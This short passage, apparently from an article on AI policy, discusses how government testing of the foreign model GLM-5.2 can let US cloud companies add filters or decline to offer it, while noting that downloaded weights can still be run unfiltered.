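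Government testing can also help buyers deal with foreign models. CAISI has no authority over Z.ai, but American cloud companies can read its findings and then add their own filters to GLM-5.2 or choose not to offer it. Either step would protect ordinary customers and make casual misuse harder. An attacker with enough computing power could still download the weights and run the model without any filter.
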